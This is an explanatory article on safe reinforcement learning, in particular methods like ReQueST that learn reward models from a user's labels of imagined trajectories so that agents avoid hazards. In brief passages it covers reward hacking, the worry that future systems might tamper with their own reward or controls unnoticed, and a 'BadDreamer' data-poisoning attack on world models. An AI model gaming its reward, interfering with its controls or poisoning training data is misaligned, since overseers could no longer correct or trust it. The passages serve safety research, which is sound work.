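# Learning to recognise unsafe states from a user's labels before an agent is deployed

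## Why learning by trial runs into hazards, and what a user can supply instead

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for what follows, and over many attempts learns to favour actions that scored well. This works badly when mistakes cannot be undone. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues observe in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) that a self-driving car that learned only in this way would have to drive off a cliff before it learned to avoid cliffs. The fall does no harm in a simulator, but many real tasks have no simulator good enough to learn in.

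People mostly learn that cliffs are dangerous by imagining a fall, and since 2019 a few papers have tried to give agents a similar ability. Rahtz and colleagues draw this comparison in a companion post, *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. In these papers, a learned model of the environment generates imagined situations, a person judges them, and a second model learns from those judgements to recognise danger before the agent acts.

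### The basic terms, on a strip of road

For example, a toy car starts on square 3 of a strip of six squares. Square 1 is a parking bay, and square 6 is past the edge of a cliff. A run ends when the car reaches either of those two squares.

The state is a complete description of the world at one moment, here the number of the square. Most practical agents see only an observation, which is a partial view such as a camera image. An action is something the agent can do next, here move forward or back. A transition is one step, written (s, a, s′) for the state, the action and the state that follows. The fatal transition in this example is (5, forward, 6). The environment's dynamics are the rule that determines which state follows. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as 3, back, 2, back, 1.

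The reward is a number attached to each transition. In this example it is +1 for entering the bay, −10 for going over the edge and 0 for everything else. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introductory course, describes reinforcement learning as the search for the policy with the highest expected return. On the strip, that policy is "always go back".

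An agent that knows none of this has to learn it by trial. If the car decides each move by a coin toss, then in two runs out of five it goes over the edge before reaching the bay. It gets no warning on the way, because squares 4 and 5 both give a reward of 0 and the −10 comes only after the fall.

A single fall would not teach an agent to avoid falling, because neural networks learn slowly from single events. Rahtz and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent to collect apples in a simulated arena without walls, and even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues ran a comparable baseline in a car-racing game in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026). That agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training, although the reward deducted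 a point for each step there.

Two learned models allow this learning to happen outside the real environment. An environment model is a network that predicts the next state from a state and an action; the papers also call it a dynamics model or a world model. It works as a simulator, but it is learned from recorded data and contains any errors that data introduced. A reward model is a network trained on a person's judgements to predict the reward that person would give. With both models, a program can work out, without moving the car, that driving forward from square 5 leads to square 6 and that square 6 is bad.

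### Safe exploration and reward modelling

The idea joins two older lines of work, of which safe exploration is the older. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that the guarantees for existing exploration algorithms tended to assume ergodicity, meaning that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Square 6 violates this assumption because no action leads back from it. Moldovan and Abbeel argued that most physical systems violate it too, and would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

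Dario Amodei and colleagues then devoted a section of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) to safe exploration, which helped make it a standard topic in AI safety research. They objected that common exploration rules ignore danger. Some rules occasionally choose a random action, while others treat any untried action as promising, which would draw the car on the strip towards the edge because it had never been there. Yet a little prior knowledge often helps a lot. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

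Engineers can hand-code responses to known hazards. For example, they can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* accepts that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand, but doubts that it can work for an agent that runs a power grid. It also suggests exploring in a simulator, but cautions that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), self-driving companies advertise that they fine-tune their algorithms on data from vehicles already on the road.

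The second line of work concerns where the reward comes from. The reward on the strip took one sentence to write down, but nobody can write an adequate formula for driving or for answering someone's email. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a research programme that learns the reward from a user's feedback and leaves the agent to work out how to earn it. The programme rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, just as a passenger who can't land a helicopter can still tell a landing from a crash.

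Reward modelling alone does not stop the car from going over the cliff. In its basic form, the agent acts in the environment and the user comments on what it does, so the user can comment on the fall only after it has happened. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) criticises the feedback methods of the time because an agent had to visit unsafe states before a user could say anything about them.

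Leike and colleagues wrote that an agent needs to learn about unsafe states "without visiting them", and suggested that a generative model, which produces new examples resembling its training data, could create hypothetical scenarios for the user to judge. They were not very confident in this idea, because videos of places the agent had never been might omit important details or make no sense to a viewer. They thought more abstract feedback, perhaps in words, might be more feasible. A year later, two of them, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, were among the researchers who tried using generated videos.

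### The problem, and the method in outline

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) starts with an agent that does not know the dynamics, so it cannot predict what its actions will do. It also does not know the rewards or which states are unsafe. A user knows the rewards and the unsafe states, in that they can label a transition on sight, but answering each question takes effort. The agent should learn to do well by the user's true reward in a test environment that has the same dynamics as the training environment but possibly different starting points. On the strip, that would be a car that trains from square 3 and then has to start work on square 5.

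The user only has to recognise unsafe states when shown them, for example by watching a short clip and saying that the car has left the road. The user does not have to foresee every hazard or define any of them. Most earlier work on safe exploration required more, typically a known reward and written constraints, or a person standing by to block bad actions.

The assumption that a user can recognise unsafe states can fail. Reddy and colleagues note that a user may be unable to meaningfully judge an agent's performance in tasks such as managing a public transit system or a long sequence of drug treatments. Rahtz and colleagues worry that future systems could interfere with their own reward or controls in ways no person would notice. In both cases the labels would be wrong or missing, and a reward model trained on them would have the same errors and gaps.

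The time a user spends answering questions matters because reinforcement learning needs so much experience. Leike and colleagues mention agents that need weeks of play to learn one Atari game, and no user can comment on all of it. Asking about randomly chosen situations would waste much of the user's time, since most reveal little about what the user wants. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a conductor must either let a train hit several people or divert it so that it hits one. A conductor who counts lives and one who refuses to do harm by diverting the train will agree whenever one of the tracks is empty. Only the rare case with more people ahead and at least one on the other track shows which conductor gave the labels. Similarly, in the cliff example, labels for squares 1 to 5 fit both a user who dreads the fall and one who has no objection to it.

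Their method, ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), has three steps. First, the researchers fit an environment model to recorded trajectories, which might come from random actions, careful human driving or past failures. Second, a program uses that model to generate imagined trajectories whose labels should improve the reward model most, and the user marks each transition as good, unsafe or neutral. Reddy and colleagues (2020), in the published conference version, describe these as "what if?" questions. The researchers train the reward model on the answers and repeat this step until the user is satisfied with the model's predictions. Third, they deploy an agent that predicts the results of possible action sequences, scores them with the reward model, carries out the start of the best one and plans again. In the 2019 experiments, the user was a program that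 read off the true reward. Rahtz and colleagues, and later Kazantzidis and colleagues, used people instead.

### Three meanings of "without visiting"

Papers on this method say that the agent learns about unsafe states without visiting them. That phrase can describe three different achievements, and they are worth keeping apart by name:

- Hazard-free reward learning: the agent never enters the hazard while the reward model is learning.
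- Hazard-free collection: nobody, human or machine, enters the hazard while gathering the data for the models.
- Hazard-free data: no recording used to train either model contains the hazard, so anything the models capture about it has to come from imagined situations and the user's labels.

Reward learning in ReQueST is hazard-free because the user labels only imagined trajectories. Whether the data and its collection are also hazard-free depends on how the recordings were made, and neither implies the other. If someone drives off the road and then deletes the recording, the remaining data is hazard-free even though collecting it was not. Using footage of accidents that would have happened anyway puts hazards into the data without causing a new accident.

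In all the experiments, the "real" environment is a game or a simulated arena. Kazantzidis and colleagues report zero unsafe states in training for their own method, which learns from a user's preferences and the reasons for them, and for their version of ReQueST, compared with 50,000 steps on grass for the agent that learned in the live environment. The zero is correct for reward learning, but it leaves out the unsafe steps taken to collect data for the environment model. To collect that data, the researchers played 600 episodes of the racing game themselves, sometimes driving unsafely on purpose so that the data would resemble a realistic record that included past failures.

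Reddy and colleagues also concede that the random actions they used to gather racing data may visit unsafe states. They argue that one environment model can serve any number of later tasks, so the risk need not be repeated for each one. That is a fair defence when the hazard is grass, but a poor one when it is a cliff, where the first visit may already be unacceptable. Their other hazard test, in which a dot must cross a square map without touching a trap, does satisfy all three meanings, because the demonstrations used to initialise the reward model never went near the trap. But the researchers had written the map's dynamics by hand, so they did not have to collect environment data and risk touching the trap in the process.

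In the most informative case, Rahtz and colleagues asked paid contractors to explore the arena thoroughly while staying away from its edge, but the contractors occasionally fell off. These falls were the only unsafe events in training the ReQueST agent, so data collection in the main experiment was almost free of hazards. The researchers then removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, trained a new environment model on the rest, collected new labels on the trajectories it generated, and trained new reward models. The falls had still happened, but the data for this second run included none of them, and the resulting agents were not significantly less safe than the original ones.

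It could work because a user can object to a fall without seeing one. The contractors who labelled the clips gave negative scores to positions close to the edge, much as a user of the toy strip might mark square 5 as bad and never be asked about square 6. Square 5 is a near-unsafe state, which is still safe but close enough to the hazard for a person to see the danger. Not every task has such states. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where almost nothing separates the safe state from the broken cup. Where near-unsafe states do exist, somebody still has to record them. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that for a car near a cliff, the states close to the edge should themselves count as the unsafe ones, so that people can collect them under controlled conditions. Somebody would still have to drive close to the edge, but not over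 it.

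## The environment model: what can be imagined from the data available

A user can object only to a danger that the imagined clip shows or suggests. What a clip can show depends on the environment model, which depends on the recordings used to train it.

### From recordings to a simulator

Reddy and colleagues define their environment model by the probability it gives to a whole trajectory τ:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × p(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})

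The first factor is the initial-state model, which gives the probability that a run starts in s₀. The other factors come from the transition model, which gives the probability of the next state given the current state and action. For the toy car, the run 3, back, 2, back, 1 has probability 1 given those moves, because every run starts on square 3 and reversing always works. A run that jumps from square 3 to square 6 has probability 0. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible.

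The formula has no factor for how likely each action is, so a program can use it to predict the results of driving that nobody would choose. It also has no reward, so one model can be used for many tasks. But the accuracy of the transition factors is limited by the recorded examples. A network trained without any example of "forward" from square 5 will still output a prediction for that move, which may be worthless.

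A lookup table would be enough for six squares. The racing game is harder, because each state is an image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. Reddy and colleagues therefore split the work between three networks:

1. An encoder compresses the image to 32 numbers.
2. A recurrent network predicts the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the action. It also carries a memory of 256 numbers from step to step, since a single image does not show how fast the car is moving. Its output is a blend of five probability distributions, which allows for several possible outcomes.
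3. A decoder turns the predicted numbers back into a picture.

To generate a clip, the program feeds each prediction back in as the input for the next step.

Rahtz and colleagues built a larger version, with 50 million weights, for the first-person view in their arena. Their encoder reads every frame of the episode so far, so the compressed state can include an apple that has gone out of view. They also trained the model on long predictions, because small errors build up when a model runs on its own output. During training, the model predicted 150 steps ahead from six random points in each recorded run, and they compared ten of the predicted images with the real frames, pixel by pixel. Each model took about two weeks to train on eight graphics processors.

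In both the racing game and the arena, every imagined clip starts from a real frame. Reddy and colleagues first had the program generate the starting frame too, but the resulting racing clips made no sense to a viewer. A hazard can therefore appear in a clip only if it lies within about 50 steps of somewhere a person or program has been.

### Who meets the hazard during data collection

*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, uses "coverage" to mean the states and actions represented in a model's training data. The possible sources of data with good coverage of danger differ in who faces that danger.

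Collecting data with random actions is the cheapest method and needs no skilled driver, but the machine does nothing to avoid hazards. An agent that moved at random in Rahtz and colleagues' arena fell off in about half of its episodes. At that rate, collecting the 15,000 trajectories behind their environment model would have involved about 7,500 falls.

Rahtz and colleagues instead had twenty contractors explore the arena carefully for eight hours each, with instructions to look at things from many angles and sometimes ignore the apples. The software randomly varied the size of their steps, because a key is either pressed or not, while the agent can move at any speed. In a physical task, the people collecting the data would bear the risk and would need the skill to get near the danger and back safely. Rahtz and colleagues note that few people could do this in a helicopter, and that general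 exploration would not cover aerobatics, which someone would have to demonstrate.

A supervisor who can override the controls makes data collection safer but can corrupt the data. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a log may pair the agent's proposed action with the outcome of the supervisor's action. Suppose the toy car tries to drive forward from square 5, the supervisor brakes, and the log records "forward". A model trained on that log would learn that driving forward from square 5 leaves the car where it is, as if there were a wall at the cliff edge.

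Using records of past failures puts nobody in new danger, but such records are scarce. According to *ReSim* (2025), which describes a driving simulator learned from video, the usual driving datasets consist mostly of competent human driving, so models trained on them are poor at depicting bad driving and the collisions that follow.

Researchers can also produce failures in a simulator, where no real car crashes. *ReSim* adds recordings from CARLA, a conventional driving simulator, where one program drives well and another picks its steering and speed at random. *SAFER* runs half-trained driving programs and scripted disturbances until something goes wrong, while an expert program records what it would have done at each point. This approach requires an existing simulator of the task, and the lack of one is a main reason for learning an environment model. Models trained only on simulated images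 also struggle with real ones, according to *ReSim*, which therefore mixes the two.

Failures can also be staged with real objects, if the objects are first made harmless. *HazardArena* (2026), a safety test for robots, used a power strip disconnected from the mains, a soft mannequin in place of a baby and an unlit cigarette. Recordings of such scenes could train an environment model, but they would show a robot pushing a fork into a socket with no ill effect. The user would have to label the scene unsafe to convey the danger.

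### Paying for the data once

The strength of Reddy and colleagues' defence of random data collection depends on the harm per task. If collection involves n visits to the hazard, each causing harm c, and the model then serves K tasks, each task's share of the total harm is nc/K.

A hundred coin-toss runs of the toy car would send about 40 cars over the edge. If the resulting model were used for ten tasks, the loss would be four cars per task, and if it were used for a thousand, the loss would be one car per 25 tasks. An agent that learned each task by live trial would lose more cars with each new task.

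However, the total is still 40 cars, and all of them fall before the first task begins. With a single, irreplaceable car, the recording would end at the first fall, after an average of one and a half successful runs, leaving hardly any data to share between tasks. If even one fall is unacceptable, the data has to come from past accidents, staged failures or people who stay clear of the edge.

The argument also requires the later tasks to have the same dynamics. Rahtz and colleagues trained a separate environment model for each of their six arenas, so their experiments did not test the saving from reusing one model.

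### Hazards that are missing from the data

Suppose the recordings contain no move forward from square 5. A network trained on the other squares may well have learned that "forward" adds one, and so predict square 6. But it would probably draw square 6 as more road instead of predicting a fall, because it extends the patterns in its data, and nothing there shows a road ending.

In one of the original tests, Reddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits in an environment that contained only the digits 5 to 9. Their method synthesised useful images of 0 to 4, but they had trained its image generator on all ten digits, so the test does not show that the generator can produce kinds of image missing from its training data.

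Rahtz and colleagues' labellers got round this problem by giving the lowest possible score to the near-unsafe floor beside the edge. Labelling near-unsafe states in this way helps only if the warning is visible and lasts long enough to appear in a clip, and if the agent can do its job without entering the marked area.

The porcelain cup held over a stone floor fails the last condition. Just before the accident, the image shows a gripper holding a cup, as it does when the task is going well. A user who labelled that image unsafe would be forbidding the robot to carry the cup at all. The reward model that Rahtz and colleagues used scores one image at a time, so it could not learn that opening the gripper is dangerous. The original ReQueST reward model scores a transition, which includes the action. In principle it could learn that opening the gripper at that height is bad, if the environment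 model can show the user what happens next.

Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording drops of plastic cups and hoping that the environment model generalises to porcelain. The imagined porcelain cup might then bounce, but a user who knows it is porcelain could still label the drop unsafe. They also suggest that the agent might not need to learn a penalty for dropping the cup if it sticks closely to well-rewarded behaviour, which here means carrying the cup with its gripper closed. They concede that this won't always work. In another version of their arena, red blocks that the agent had to avoid touching stood between it and the apples, so it needed to learn a penalty for touching them.

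Since 2025, large video models have offered another way to depict hazards that a robot's own recordings lack. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) took Google's Veo 2, which had been trained on a large and general collection of videos, and trained it further on recordings of robots. They then edited a hazard into an image of a scene and had the model generate video of what a given robot policy would do there. In one clip, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still inside. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

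That is good evidence that broad training can make up for missing robot data, although Veo's general training videos may well have included many hands, laptops and scissors. Viewers again had to infer the harm, in this case that the screen might break. Choromanski and colleagues used the clips to test finished policies, not to train a reward model.

### A robot trained inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) also uses a video model for training. Its policy is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm, which has to move objects without touching an obstacle. The researchers adapted Wan 2.2, an openly available video generator, using 1,500 simulated recordings for each group of four tasks. Half of the recordings contained a collision. They also used these recordings to train a small "safety head", a network that estimates the probability of contact.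 Its labels came from the simulator's record of contacts, so no user was involved.

For each starting image, the policy proposes 16 different action sequences, and the video model generates the results eight steps at a time. One network scores the generated frames for success at the task. The safety head scores each step for risk, and the cost of a sequence is the average of its 16 riskiest steps, so a brief collision does not get lost in a long run. The program then compares each sequence with the other 15:

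advantage = relative reward − η × relative cost

Training makes the actions in high-advantage sequences more likely. It also raises η, the weight on the risk penalty, when the average cost is above a set limit and lowers it when the average cost is below.

The main measure was safe success, the share of attempts that completed the task without touching the obstacle. The table compares the new policy with the one it started from and with SafeVLA, an earlier method that learns from live trials in the simulator.

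| Test | Starting policy | SafeVLA | Trained in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, obstacle near the target | 39.00% | 45.00% | 53.25% |
| Simulator, obstacle farther away but in the path | 43.38% | 49.50% | 49.62% |
| Real robot arms, five tasks | 10% | 36% | 70% |

All the methods had trained on the first arrangement of obstacles. The advantage over SafeVLA disappeared on the second, which was new to them. The real-robot result is the most striking, but it rests on ten trials per task. To adapt the system to real arms, the researchers used only collision-free demonstrations, so every collision in the training data was simulated. They needed 750 unsafe recordings for each group of four tasks, whereas a single SafeVLA training run produced 4,282. This shows that dangerous data can be collected once and shared between tasks.

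A further test casts doubt on how much the predicted future helped the safety head. By default, the head takes the current state and the proposed actions as input, which gave 48% safe success on one task. With only the predicted future as input, safe success fell to 36%, about the same as with no safety head (38%). With both kinds of input it was 50%, but the robot completed slightly fewer tasks overall. *SafeDojo* suggests that accumulating errors may have made the predictions a noisy signal of danger.

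### How imagined scenes go wrong

Different prediction errors damage a hazard query in different ways. In Rahtz and colleagues' arena, the most common visible fault was blur. Labellers were instructed to score a clip 0 if it was too blurry to make out, the same score as an uneventful view of a wall. A hazard hidden by blur would therefore enter the training data as neutral, and an agent that later generated the same blur while planning would treat it as harmless.

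Apples also shimmered in and out of view as the agent moved. If a red block disappeared in the same way, the user would see the agent crossing empty floor and would have no reason to object. The user's label would be correct for the picture, but the reward model would learn nothing about blocks from it, and the planner would treat a route through a real block as clear. An attacker can also cause this fault. Wang and colleagues' BadDreamer attack adds a rider to the opening of training videos but leaves the rider out of what follows, so a model trained on those videos learns to drop a visible rider from its forecasts.

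The opposite fault, inventing an object, does less harm to the reward model because a user can still correctly label a picture of an object that does not exist. It wastes some of the user's time and may send the agent on a needless detour. When no red block was visible in the first frame, Rahtz and colleagues' model put blocks in arbitrary places, so the researchers chose starting positions from which the blocks could be seen. Newer models also invent objects. In one of Choromanski and colleagues' clips, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

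Over long clips, whole scenes in the arena could degrade into a jumble of colours, which limits queries to hazards that develop quickly. Even the Veo clips lasted only eight seconds, and their makers list consistent clips of a minute or more as a future goal. Rahtz and colleagues found that the gains from more data levelled off at around 100,000 trajectories, with some blur and shimmering remaining, and concluded that their network's design was probably the limit.

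A user is least likely to notice a model's error when the predicted image is sharp. If the model wrongly shows a speeding car stopping in time at the cliff edge, the user will label the clip safe. Wang and colleagues stress that a model can predict well on average and still be wrong about which of two actions is safer. It may also be overconfident where it has little data. A planner makes this worse because it searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, and so tends to select actions for which the prediction is too optimistic. Compression can also discard a detail that matters for safety, even when the encoder preserves everything that matters for the reward.

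Rahtz and colleagues looked for such errors by steering through the simulated arena with a keyboard, for example to see what happened if they walked off the edge backwards. This method can reveal a wrong consequence only if someone thinks to try the action and knows what should happen. Systematic measurements are rare. In the works they cite, Wang and colleagues found few experiments that measured both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the actual risk of plans based on its predictions.

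## How the imagined situations are chosen

An environment model can generate any number of clips, but a user will label only a few hundred, so the program needs a rule for choosing which to show.

### The ideal rule

Ideally, the program would show the clip with the greatest value of information, which is the amount by which the user's answer should improve the agent's later performance:

value of information = expected return after hearing the answer − expected return without it

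Suppose the toy car starts on square 3 and the user has not yet labelled square 6. The program assigns even odds to a reward of −10 (a cliff) and +2 (a better parking bay). Going forward has an expected return of −4, so without a label the car would go back to the bay on square 1 and earn +1. If the program first shows the user a clip of the car entering square 6, there is an even chance that the answer is +2 and the car can go forward instead. The expected return rises from 1 to 1.5, so the clip is worth 0.5. A clip of the car moving from square 3 to square 4 is worth nothing if no plausible answer would change the car's route, even if the program's estimate for that move is very uncertain.

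The value of information is easy to work out for a strip with two sensible plans, but infeasible to compute in the racing game. For each possible answer to a clip, the program would have to retrain the reward model, work out how an agent would drive, and estimate how much the user would like the result. With three possible labels for each of 50 steps, a single clip has 3⁵⁰ possible answers, or about 7 × 10²³. The program would have to repeat this for every clip it considered. Reddy and colleagues therefore replace the value of information with four scores that take less computation, each of which is a proxy for part of it.

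### The objective

ReQueST chooses the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is the acquisition function, which scores how useful the user's labels for this clip should be. The probability p(τ) comes from the environment model and measures how plausible the clip is. Its logarithm is close to zero for a likely clip and very negative for an unlikely one, so the second term penalises implausible clips. The constant λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty.

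For example, suppose one imagined clip shows the toy car driving from square 3 to square 6 in three moves. The environment model gives each move a probability of 0.9, so log p is about −0.3. Another clip shows the car jumping straight from square 3 to square 6, which has a probability of 0.001, so log p is about −6.9. If J is 2 for the drive and 3 for the jump, the method chooses the jump when λ is below about 0.15 and the drive when λ is above that.

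The environment model and the reward model are both neural networks, so the program can calculate how a small change to any part of a clip would change the total score, and does not have to try clips at random. It makes the changes that raise the score, recalculates, and repeats until the score stops improving. This is the same procedure that trains a network, except that the program adjusts the clip and keeps the networks' weights fixed.

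### Disagreement between reward networks

One acquisition function looks for clips on which several reward networks disagree. Reddy and colleagues train an ensemble of m networks on the same labels from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a probability for each possible label. The score is

J_u(τ) = sum over the steps of τ of (1/m) × [KL(p₁ ‖ p̄) + … + KL(p_m ‖ p̄)]

where pᵢ is the prediction of network i and p̄ is the average prediction. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they match, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

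Suppose there are two networks, and for one step they give "unsafe" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5. The divergence of the first network from that average is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

The second network has the same divergence by symmetry, so the step scores 0.37. The highest possible score with two networks is 0.69, which occurs when one gives the step a probability of 1 of being unsafe and the other gives it a probability of 0.

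If both networks give a probability of 0.5, each matches the average and the step scores zero. That is reasonable if the user labels such steps inconsistently, for example when one wheel is on the kerb, because one more label would not settle the question. But the score is also zero if both networks give a real hazard a probability of 0.01, so the function misses mistakes that the networks share. The networks can all make the same confident mistake because they learn from the same labels, which may have gaps.

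According to DeepMind, the disagreement clip in the racing game showed the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down. This fits the formula, which adds up disagreement over every step, so a clip scores well if the car stays where the networks disagree.

### Highest and lowest predicted reward

Two more functions use the reward that the ensemble expects for each step, written r̂:

J₊(τ) = sum of r̂ over the steps of τ

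J₋(τ) = −J₊(τ)

Maximising J₊ produces the clip with the highest predicted reward. This helps to find reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score for behaviour the user does not want. Suppose the toy car's reward model correctly predicts high reward at the bay at one end of the strip, but wrongly predicts it at the other end too. The clip might then show the car going over the cliff. The user marks the fall unsafe, and retraining corrects the model before any real car moves. The agent will later plan by searching for high predicted reward, so these clips show the user in advance what it would try to do.

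Highest-reward clips cannot reveal scores that are too low. If the model wrongly gives the bay a low score, the clip it rates highest will never go there. Once the model correctly predicts what the user likes best, labelling these clips also does little to improve it.

Maximising J₋ produces the clip with the lowest reward predicted by the reward model. Hazards are often rare in ordinary behaviour, so without these clips the user might label very few unsafe states. The clips can also expose false alarms: if one shows a harmless stretch of road, the user can label it as harmless, and the agent will not have to avoid it. However, if the model mistakes a hazard for ordinary road, it predicts a middling reward, so searching for the lowest or highest predicted reward does not target that hazard.

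DeepMind describes the highest-reward racing clip as a car driving down the road and making a turn. In the lowest-reward clip, the car leaves the road as quickly as it can. This again fits a reward summed over steps, because each extra step on the grass lowers the total.

### Novelty

The last function, J_n, does not use predicted rewards and gives higher scores to clips that are farther from those the user has already labelled. It can therefore find a hazard even when every reward network confidently mispredicts its reward, provided that the hazard looks different from the labelled clips.

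The weakness of choosing situations for their novelty is that most unfamiliar situations have nothing to do with what the user cares about. In the racing game, the novelty clip showed the car standing still. That may have been unlike anything in the labelled clips, but it gives little information about good or dangerous driving.

Even together, the four functions can miss an unsafe state. Suppose a track has potholes, and all the networks confidently treat them as ordinary tarmac. The networks don't disagree, the predicted reward is neither high nor low, and a small dark patch hardly changes a clip's distance from earlier clips. The user would then see a pothole only if a clip chosen for another reason happened to include one.

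### The algorithm, step by step

Reddy and colleagues combine these pieces in a loop:

1. Fit the environment model to the recorded trajectories. Start with an empty set of labels and an ensemble of reward networks with random weights.
2. Take one of the four acquisition functions and find the clip that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ).
3. Show the clip to the user, who gives a label r to each transition (s, a, s′). Add each labelled transition (s, a, r, s′) to the training set.
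4. Do the same for the other three functions, so that each round produces four clips.
5. Retrain every reward network on all the labels collected so far, adjusting its weights to make those labels as probable as possible.
6. Return to step 2, unless the user is satisfied with the reward model's predictions. In that case, deploy an agent that plans with both models.

Retraining changes which clips come next. After the user marks a fall as unsafe, that fall no longer has the highest predicted reward, so the search moves on to the next candidate.

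In the first round, the networks have random weights, so their disagreement is arbitrary, and so is the clip with the highest predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues avoided this problem in their arena by beginning with 500 clips generated from random actions. They trained a first reward model on a contractor's scores for those clips, then used it to create 200 more, half for the highest predicted reward and half for the lowest. They left out disagreement and novelty, which made the method simpler but removed the two functions that can be used to search for a hazard to which the reward model gives a middling score.

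The search is slow. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that their version of ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to generate each 50-step clip in the racing game. Their best ReQueST model needed 75 clips, so the user had to wait about four hours for the computer, compared with about 1 hour and 40 minutes spent giving labels. A faster computer would shorten the wait, but the researchers point out that harder environments may need more optimisation steps per clip. They suggest letting a person drive inside the learned simulator instead, which in their test also produced more varied clips.

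### Realistic clips and informative clips

The constant λ determines how closely a clip follows the environment model. With λ = 0, the plausibility term disappears and the program can set every state in the clip freely. Hazards are then easy to reach, since the program could place the toy car directly on square 6 without finding a route there. But it can also create states that could never occur. In the racing game, the program sets the 32 numbers that represent a compressed image, and many combinations decode to a picture that no one could interpret.

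With λ = ∞, any departure from the environment model carries an infinite penalty, so every state must be the one that the model predicts from the previous state and action. The program can therefore optimise only the actions. Rahtz and colleagues used this form in the arena. They took a real frame from recordings that they had held back from the environment model's training, then worked back through the reward model and the environment model to calculate how changing each action would change the predicted reward. The resulting clip follows the learned dynamics, including any errors in them, and can show only hazards that can be reached from that frame.

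A search over actions also needs a reward model that responds to small changes in those actions. Besides continuous scores, Rahtz and colleagues tried the three labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", with "good" reserved for when the agent eats an apple. They suspected that these labels made optimisation harder, because a small change of direction would leave the prediction at "neutral" and provide no signal to guide the search. The reward models trained on these labels were too poor to test this idea.

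Racing clips all start from a real frame, but λ still affects how realistic the rest looks. On their project page, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues compare clips made with two settings of λ. The clips described so far came from the setting that favoured realism. With the setting that favoured information, the highest-reward, lowest-reward and disagreement clips showed similar but less realistic and more extreme behaviour. Only the novelty clip changed completely, with the car heading for the edge of the map, where the game draws only white, instead of standing still.

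Reddy and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and found that the best one varied from domain to domain, so anyone applying the method to a new task would have to tune λ again. Their simulated user could label a bizarre clip as easily as a normal one, so the tests could not measure the main drawback of a low λ, which is that people may not understand the clips.

A later study with real people suggests that this drawback matters. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a robot learn which objects to avoid carrying coffee over and which kinds of ground to avoid on a delivery. The user saw two routes at a time and picked one. CRED generates varied guesses about the user's preferences, plans the best route under each guess, and shows the pair of routes whose comparison should most reduce uncertainty about those preferences. Users with different priorities may choose the same route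 in one scene but different routes in another, so CRED can also redesign the scene, for example by moving objects on the table or changing a grass path to gravel. It builds its scenes in conventional simulators, which avoids the errors of a learned simulator.

Tung and colleagues compared CRED with an alternative that built its questions from random routes in random scenes. When a simulated user answered the questions, the random routes did well on the delivery task, partly because they did not have to reach the destination and so could cover more kinds of ground. But when 25 people answered six questions per task, they found the random routes harder to compare. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave random routes a median rating of 4.5 for ease of comparison and CRED a 6. On the delivery task, the correlation between the reward learned from their answers and the intended one was 0.57 with random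 routes and 0.78 with CRED.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) constrains the imagined situations even less than λ = 0 does. Its method, EARS, uses no environment model or recordings. Two language models first discuss the task and agree on a short list of measurable features. For a pandemic policy, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The program then creates an "imagined trajectory" by drawing a random total for each feature from a plausible range. It generates many of these and selects the pair whose ranking is most uncertain, using disagreement within an ensemble as one measure. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare.

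Nothing ensures that an imagined outcome is possible. For example, one might combine no lockdown with no infections. Even so, EARS often worked well in simulation. In an insulin task, a language model answered the comparisons from a realistic written description of the goals. The rank correlation between the learned reward's ordering of trajectories and the true ordering was 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly from the same description. In a traffic task, writing the reward function directly did better, with a correlation of 0.27 compared with −0.03 for EARS. Results were much worse when the program drew random values for the raw observations instead of the chosen features.

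No person labelled anything in these tests. In the tests that used the true reward as the labeller, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first had to fit a second function to real trajectories, because the true reward could not score the imagined ones. That function also scored impossible outcomes, but a doctor or an official might not be able to judge them. The paper leaves open whether people can reason usefully about outcomes that could not happen.

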